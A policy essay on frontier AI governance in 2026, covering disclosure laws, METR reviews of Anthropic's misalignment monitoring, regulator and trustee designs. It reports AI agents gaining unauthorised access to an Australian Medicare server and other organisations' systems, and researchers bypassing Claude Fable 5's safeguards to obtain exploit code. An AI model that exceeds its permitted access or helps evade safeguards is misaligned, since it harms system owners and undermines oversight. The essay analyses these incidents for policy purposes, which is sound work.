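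Both state laws could also disappear. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also discusses a leaked bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would have replaced so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than no bill at all. Amodei replies that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

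### Evidence behind a redaction

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a good test of what disclosure can achieve because it goes well beyond what any of these laws require. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues in steps that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from lesser kinds. Monitoring of internal use is an important part of the last claim, and a long appendix explains how it works.

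Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in October in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from Anthropic's internal version and had no other special access. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

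A reader of the public version would therefore have reached roughly the right conclusion for partly the wrong reason. The reason matters more over time because good monitoring may keep the risk low even when the next model is more capable, whereas limited capabilities will keep it low only until models become able to do more damage.

The section on automated research had a similar problem. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk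 Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

The public sentence is hard to call false, because the central estimate was below 2 and Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low. But the redaction removed the uncertainty and kept the reassuring part of the estimate. A reader deciding whether to worry would have learned more from "about 2, and possibly above it".

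### Three months to Canberra

Incident notices are supposed to be faster and simpler than risk reports. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct an incident to which no duty to give notice applied. Early on June 19, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server carry out its instructions and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

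OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On September 10 it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the responsible agency, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*).

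The news reached his office 92 days after the breach. OpenAI had no record of the breach for the first 54 days, then took 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and the news took another 9 days to reach his office from elsewhere in the Australian government. A legal deadline that runs from discovery can shorten only the 29-day period. Counting from August 12, New York's 72-hour deadline would have ended on August 15, saving 26 days, and California's 15-day deadline would have ended on August 27, saving 14.

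The laws probably wouldn't have applied anyway. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that reads files on a government server doesn't clearly fit any of these, and New York borrowed key definitions from California. The EU's category for serious cybersecurity breaches is a closer fit. Still, a notice under any of these rules would have gone to officials in Sacramento, New York or Brussels, and the Australian government would have had to wait for one of them to pass it on. A duty to notify a system's owner of any unauthorised access would have suited this case much better.

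The 54 days are harder to deal with, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* quotes people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI also didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. A deadline that starts at discovery may even discourage a company from searching its logs, since each incident it finds creates a duty to report.

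Outside scrutiny seems to help developers find incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR and came across a set that its scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A law could provide some of the same benefit by requiring developers to search regularly and report what they searched.

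### How much companies disclose

Academic researchers compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the broadest measure of disclosure. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators that cover how it built its main model, what the model can do and what happens after release. Companies can submit their own reports, and the researchers gather public information on those that don't. The average score fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. IBM scored highest, with 95. Among the leading American developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute and the effects of their models once in use.

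Scores fell partly because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies that had not taken part before. But the revised indicators alone seem unlikely to explain Meta's drop from 60 to 31. The scores also date from before SB 53 took effect, so they reflect what companies did when disclosure was largely voluntary.

The index measures whether a company disclosed something, not whether what it disclosed was reassuring, so a company could score well by describing a dangerous model in detail. IBM's result is admirable, but IBM isn't racing to build the most capable systems and has less to hide.

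### What disclosure costs

The drawback of disclosure that companies mention most is that it could expose trade secrets, and Anthropic gave this reason for redacting METR's November assessment. People also disagree about whether publishing such details makes rivals race harder. SB 53 lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, provided it describes the kind of material it removed and why, but the developer doesn't have to say whether that material would change a reader's mind.

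The security worry is more persuasive in some cases than others. An exact account of what a monitor misses would help anyone trying to misuse the model, and could end up in later models' training data. A notice about a hole in a government server is dangerous until the hole is closed. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. These are good reasons to delay disclosure, but most of them no longer apply once the flaw is fixed.

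SB 53 punishes false statements and failure to follow a published framework, which gives a company a reason to promise as little as possible in any document the law covers. In criticism that Mowshowitz reproduces, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin accuses Anthropic of doing roughly this. He says the company wrote a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's voluntary report contains some awkward admissions, including one, listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, that unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Stricter penalties could produce more reports but fewer admissions like that one. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by punishing concealment heavily and making clear that companies will not be fined for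 candour.

The most serious objection is that nobody may have the power to act on what they read. If a large developer reported that its new model was very dangerous, and its framework allowed the release anyway, California's attorney general would have no obvious case under SB 53, because the company would have told the truth and followed its own policy. Customers might leave, investors might complain, and a court might later use the report as evidence of carelessness, but the model would already be out. The European Commission, by contrast, can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, so it could act on the same report.

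### Showing different things to different people

The usual response to worries about secrecy and security is tiered disclosure. The public sees the framework, the main conclusions and a description of what has been left out. Vetted researchers see the evidence under a duty of confidentiality. Government gets the rest, including unfixed vulnerabilities and details of internal use.

Parts of this already exist. California's quarterly summaries go only to officials, while the EU's AI Office receives full reports and the public sees summaries of them. The best example of the middle tier so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated at the start of the report that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

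Each tier can fail. Government needs staff who can understand the reports, and California sends its reports to an office that mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. Someone also has to read what arrives, as the Services Australia case showed. In the researchers' tier, someone has to decide who counts as vetted, and if developers decide, they may prefer lenient researchers. Developers also have an incentive to put embarrassing material in whichever tier has the fewest readers, so a regulator would need the power to move it back. For the same reason, confidential material should become public by default after a fixed time unless the company can show that it is still dangerous.

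The October review shows how the middle tier can work. Jurkovic and colleagues were able to report that the withheld examples lowered their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, without publishing the examples. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but did neither. A law could remove a company's right to block such a statement while still letting the company withhold the examples.

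## A regulator or standards body that can delay a release

Disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 let a developer decide whether to release a model, even if its own report on the model is alarming. In the summer of 2026, the advocacy group ARI pointed out that no law in force or proposed at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Developers can promise to delay a release, but they have less reason to keep that promise once a rival goes ahead. A regulator with authority over all developers can impose the same delay on each of them.

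In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei argues that the government should treat frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory testing and a power to block or reverse a release. He says he came to this view gradually. He thinks disclosure was the right policy in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take and a detailed law would probably have required the wrong things. Anthropic had repeatedly seen this problem in its own voluntary policy. He writes that when a list of requirements is fixed, those that hardly matter can easily take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that a frontier model could threaten the security of banks and infrastructure.

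His own reasoning implies that the case is stronger when the risk is hacking than when it is loss of control, because testers can count the software flaws a model finds but still have no settled way to measure loss of control.

### Drugs and aircraft

A regulator can let something harmful through or hold back something useful. The best-known example of a delay that saved people is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. An American company applied to sell it in 1960. Under the law of the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected more than 10,000 children worldwide but few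 in the United States. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had not objected in time.

Aircraft certification shows that the power to block a product is of little use if the regulator doesn't understand what it is approving. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, after leaving much of the detailed work to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system that many pilots had never heard of pushed the planes' noses down. The FAA then grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. AI regulators could not count on being able to correct a mistake this way, because an AI model can't be recalled once its weights are on the internet.

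The harm from delay is harder to see. Amodei estimates that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory system, and patients die in that time of diseases the drug would have treated. Most of them never know that a drug could have helped. AIDS patients in the 1980s did know, and after they protested outside the FDA's headquarters, the agency created a faster route to approval. Officials get blamed much more often for approving a drug that maims people than for approving a drug late, so they have a reason to be too cautious. But clinical trials take up most of the seven to eight years, and the FDA's target for reviewing a standard application is ten months. An AI regulator would therefore not necessarily save much time by reviewing evidence faster, because producing useful evidence would be the slow part.

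A rough calculation shows when a delay is worth its cost. Suppose that holding back a model for a month costs its users $200 million in lost benefits, and that the review would catch half of all dangerous models. If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of it is above 0.4 per cent, or one in 250. For a disaster of $1 billion, the smallest amount of damage that California counts as catastrophic, the chance would have to be above 40 per cent. These figures are invented, but the calculation may help explain why most proposals cover only a few models and the gravest dangers. By the same reasoning, a review that catches very few dangerous models is hard to justify, however short it is.

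### What the rules have to settle

The first design choice is what triggers a review. Compute is easy to measure before training starts, but it is a poor predictor of what the finished model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Measured capability is a more direct indicator of danger, but nobody can measure it until the model exists. The rules must also specify which step has to wait for the review: more training, use by the company's own staff, or release.

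The outcome of a safety review may currently depend on who bears the burden of proof. In October, METR thought the risk from misalignment at Anthropic was probably low but could not confidently rule it out. Anthropic's models would have failed a review that required the company to prove them safe, but passed one that required a regulator to prove them dangerous. A rule that puts the whole burden on developers could therefore amount to a pause until the science improves. Some people would welcome that, but legislators should understand this effect before they vote.

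Time limits matter for the race with China. If a review delays everything that follows, 30 days uses up about a seventh of the average American lead of seven months, and 90 days uses up more than two-fifths. A deadline protects developers from an official who never answers, but the law also has to specify what happens when the deadline passes, and the thalidomide case is a good argument against automatic approval. Developers also need a way to appeal. If an appeal suspends the order, the company can release the model before the court rules, but if it doesn't, a mistaken order may do most of its damage before a judge reviews it.

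### Three designs

Amodei published his essay with a legislative proposal from Anthropic (2026). A month later Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The federal government already had its own scheme, which the White House set out in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2.

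| | Anthropic's proposal | Hassabis's standards body | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10²⁵ training operations, by a developer with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Scores on benchmarks that the body sets and updates | Hacking ability above a classified threshold |
| Assessor | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Federal agencies |
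| Time for review | No fixed period | Up to 30 days before release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Who can block a release | An agency, perhaps only through a court | The body, once passing its tests becomes compulsory | Nobody |
| Burden of proof | The agency must show one of four violations | The developer must pass | None |
| Appeal | Fast review by a court | None proposed | None needed |

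Anthropic's proposal is less like aircraft certification than Amodei's comparison suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified it. Under Anthropic's plan, an independent evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report, which could be several months old, and wouldn't have to finish before the next model came out. The agency could act if required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

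The rule about time and access may be the most useful part of this proposal. A complaint like Apollo's about its limited access at OpenAI could delay OpenAI's next release, so developers would have a strong reason to let evaluators see more.

The agency could not act on its own judgement of the risk. Anthropic offers this limit as one possible protection against officials who might punish a company for its politics. But if the evaluator missed a danger that the agency's own experts had spotted, the agency could not act on it. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), the heads of the leading companies mostly agree on the dangers, and their main disagreement is over this question of whether the government alone should have the final say.

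Hassabis would give that job to a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes FINRA as a private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under the oversight of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI body would also use industry money, to hire first-rate researchers and pay for large-scale testing. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model from any country would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write secret ones so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

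Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough, which neither of the other designs includes. He told Axios in July that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, and that the other leaders agreed with the idea in broad terms.

The plan's weak point is the move from voluntary to compulsory. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were ready, and the companies paying for the body might prefer the tests to stay experimental. FINRA never had to persuade brokers to join, because American law requires nearly all who deal with the public to do so. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported growing support for the plan but questioned whether it was a good one.

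The executive order stops at the voluntary stage. It directs the government to develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered". A developer may then give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. According to EY, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already announced early-access agreements with some companies on May 5.

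An earlier draft went further, allowing up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump was due to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The final order covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at breaking into computers.

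### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The government forced a model off the market ten days after signing an order that ruled out licensing. Most of the details come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the intervention was unnecessary.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It shared an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When the government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on both models on June 12, barring foreign nationals from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.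 Willison (2026) used a script to log when his access ended, at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time that day.

Anthropic said at first that it had received "only" verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. In its later tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit. The company still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

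The episode shows that a government can act quickly enough to stop a model. Officials acted three days after the release, and Anthropic complied within hours. But the rule they used was designed for another purpose. It was based on nationality, although an American criminal could exploit the bypass as easily as a foreign one, and it addressed the danger only because Anthropic could not apply it selectively. If Anthropic's tests are right, the withdrawal also did little to keep the capability from attackers, who could have used other models. Defenders lost a good tool for more than two weeks.

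Anthropic concluded that the industry needs a common scale for the severity of such bypasses, so that developers and governments can agree on when to act. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on how much a bypass helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on how much it helps an attacker.

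The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, and ARI described the two interventions together as a de facto licensing scheme. The scheme had no published standard, deadline or clear route of appeal. Opponents of regulation have as much reason to object to that as supporters do.

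### The bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to write such rules. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would separate routine checking from the power to stop a model.

The routine checks would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would examine the company's safeguards, including those for internal use, and report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the plan was adequate. King praises this arrangement in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*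 for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date.

A verifier could not block anything. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. Here is how long such an order could last:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary issues a provisional order, without warning if the danger leaves no time for it |
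| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Latest decision after a hearing requested on day 10, with the Secretary bearing the burden of proof |
| 45 | The order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding |

Breaking an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day, and someone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. That fine is more than twice the average daily revenue of a company that takes in $5 billion over three years.

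The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision looks like a response to what happened in June, but it might not have made much difference then. An official could say that an export control served another purpose, such as keeping technology from a rival state. Courts could also review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, so the episode could have ended before an ordinary appeal reached a judge.

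A larger gap lies between the routine checks and the emergency power. If a verifier reports that a company's safeguards are inadequate but that no catastrophe is imminent, the company must reply and publish a redacted report, but the bill sets no penalty for leaving the safeguards as they are. Regulations might later require corrections. Without them, the checks only provide disclosure, though to a better-informed reader. The evaluator in OpenAI's own proposal could not block deployment either, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

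The FRONTIER Act has been pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In the Senate, negotiators had a draft in mid-September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By September 29 bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would introduce a joint bill before the November election (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January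 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Who does the reviewing

The usual worry about regulators is that the industry ends up controlling them. When Amodei published his essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that he would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance. The thresholds in all these proposals partly address this worry by exempting small companies. They help less with a company that is about to become a serious competitor and must suddenly pay for reviews that its rivals can easily afford.

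Industry influence over the tests may be a bigger problem. The companies would pay for Hassabis's standards body, and under the FRONTIER Act each developer would choose its own verifier, which might then go easy on the developer to keep its business. The bill would make verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, although they could lose their licences if models they had approved lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic's proposal has better protections against industry influence. A government agency could rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random, and a common fund could pay them. Industry money doesn't rule out an independent decision. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, but they don't get to pick their reviewers.

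A regulator outside the industry's control still needs people who understand the models. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that policymakers would have to build much of what OpenAI's plan depends on, including the institutions that would do the assessing. The government has also lost some of the people it would need. The NSA's former chief AI officer and the former chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute, who co-wrote *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), both now work at think tanks. A standards body outside the civil service could pay more, which is probably the best argument for Hassabis's design, but it would still take time to set up. The FRONTIER Act's verification duty would begin no sooner than a year after the first capable verifier got its licence, and companies could release several generations of models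 before then at the recent pace of development.

Internal use is the hardest to cover. Hassabis's review and the executive order both apply only when a company plans a release, so a company could use a model for months to build its successor without triggering either. Anthropic's proposal would have risk reports cover internal use, but the agency's main remedies concern deployment. Only the FRONTIER Act would clearly let the government suspend a model used only inside the company, but the government would first have to learn of the danger.

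A review that applies only at release could make the problem worse. While customers wait 30 days, the developer's researchers can keep using the new model, and they gain more from it as AI does more of the research. Legislators could avoid this by starting the review when staff first get access and limiting what they may use the model for until the review ends. Anthropic already makes its researchers wait 14 days. A law could require the same wait at its competitors and have an outside evaluator examine the model during that time.

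## Giving the decision to trustees or citizens

Test results alone can't determine whether a company should release a model. Two sensible people could read METR's October conclusion that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low but not ruled out, and disagree about what to do next, perhaps because they stand to gain different amounts. A founder with billions of dollars in shares gains a great deal from an early release, while most people share the risk and gain only a slightly better chatbot. Some reformers therefore care less about which tests a company runs than about who acts on the results, and they want the decision-makers to include people who don't profit from speed.

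Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, argues in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that even appeals for caution leave out ordinary people. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed "We Must Act Now", which asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI for society's benefit. Landemore points out that the statement mentions society only as a beneficiary. She wants citizens to deliberate on how AI is governed. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried something less radical by giving trustees or a charity power over the company's board.

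### What a benefit corporation changes

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed to list its shares, its directors have to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

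Directors of such a company may therefore delay a model at the shareholders' expense, but nobody outside the company can make them. Anthropic conceded in a 2023 post, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that this legal form doesn't make directors accountable to anyone except shareholders. Delaware law lets holders of as little as $2 million of a listed company's stock sue over how its directors balance shareholders' interests against other interests. At Anthropic's closing price on November 20, 2026, that is about 22,500 shares. People who own no shares can't bring that suit, even if a model harms them.

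### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. When it set up a business in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept full control. The board owed its duty to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no vote or seat on the board.

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples. Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chair, resigned the same day. By the end of Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to both men and to anyone who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though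 he had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The board had the legal right to do what it did, and no investor or employee had the right to reverse it. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That might have been true if destroying OpenAI had removed the danger, but with Microsoft's offer open, the staff would probably have continued their work at a company that no nonprofit controlled.

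The episode is good evidence that a board's legal powers do little if the staff can leave together for a rival. It is weaker evidence about whether a board can slow development, because WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. A board that kept its chief executive and delayed one model would give employees much less reason to revolt. Explaining the decision immediately would also help. Helen Toner, one of the directors, gave detailed reasons in May 2024, six months after Altman returned, including that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

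### The OpenAI Foundation

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Critics objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, began asking questions. In a May letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said the nonprofit would stay in control and become a significant shareholder in a new public benefit corporation.

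The change took effect that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general also secured 20 concessions, by the count of Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics. The one the coalition considers most important requires directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) expressly forbids them to weigh shareholders' financial interests on those questions. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, must weigh those interests even when deciding whether a model is safe.

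The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also demand further safeguards or halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Few outsiders at other developers have such immediate power.

But the Foundation still has a profit motive. It owned about 26 per cent of the company when the restructuring closed, so a delay that hurt the share price would also shrink the money it has for charity. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, joined both boards at the same time, as the OpenAI Foundation announced. Directors who have approved a release for the company are unlikely to review it impartially for the Foundation.

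The appointment of Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, is more promising. The OpenAI Foundation gave him a seat on its own board and on the safety committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can question a release that he had no part in approving.

### A promise to help a rival

OpenAI committed in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

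The promise was meant to reduce the pressure to rush in the last stage of a race. If the runner-up has promised to join the leader instead of trying to overtake it, the leader can spend a few more months on safety without losing its lead. The runner-up gives up its chance of winning, but its researchers can help make the leader's system safe.

It is unclear when OpenAI would have to give up and help a rival. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and people could argue for years about whether a system qualifies. It suggested that a typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" and left the details to case-by-case agreements, but it didn't say whose estimate would count. Suppose OpenAI put Anthropic's chance at 55 per cent and its own at 60. Anthropic would meet the typical condition,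 but OpenAI could still say that Anthropic wasn't going to build AGI first. OpenAI also judges whether the rival is safety-conscious enough to deserve help, and it is unlikely to be generous after years of competing.

OpenAI has not acted on its Charter's promise, and in late 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic and Google for the lead. The 2025 agreements put the mission into the company's certificate of incorporation, where the attorneys general can enforce it. This strengthens the promise only indirectly, because the directors could sincerely believe that humanity would benefit most if OpenAI won. The promise would be more credible if OpenAI named the tests that would trigger it and let someone else score them.

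### The trust that elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust two months before the crisis at OpenAI. The Trust has five seats, for people with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Since then, the trustees have chosen new ones, for one-year terms with no limit on renewals. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four who were serving in October, when the fifth seat was empty: Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

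None of the four trustees made their name in AI research, though the original trustees included Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can get technical advice from METR, whose staff already work in Anthropic's offices, so their lack of expertise matters less than whether they would act on bad news.

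The Trust's power comes from a single special share. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a plan for the trustees to elect a growing number of directors, and they now elect four of the seven. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains how the November listing divided the remaining power. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold another special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, enough to elect the other three directors. Everyone who bought ordinary shares divides the remaining 49.9 per cent. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of the company, but their shares carry no general vote.

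Investors who want Anthropic to move faster therefore can't vote for that, but the founders can. The founders' control will probably last a long time. Lichtenberg reports that their special share lapses only after the group has had fewer than three of its seven founders for 90 days. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares.

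| | Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks its members | The sitting trustees | The sitting directors |
| Financial stake in the company | None | About 26 per cent at the restructuring |
| Company directors it appoints | Four of seven | All |
| How it could stop a model | Mainly by persuading or replacing directors | Its safety committee can halt a release |
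| What directors weigh on safety | Shareholders, people affected and the public purpose | The mission alone |
| Who can overrule or restrain it | Founders and employees acting together | The attorneys general, through the courts |

Anthropic's trustees couldn't order the company to postpone a training run, because its filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). Anthropic does have to warn them before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The Trust can also block important decisions on terms that Anthropic hadn't disclosed, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz (*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, 2026). Unless that power covered the training run, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they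 elected, or replace them with people willing to overrule Amodei.

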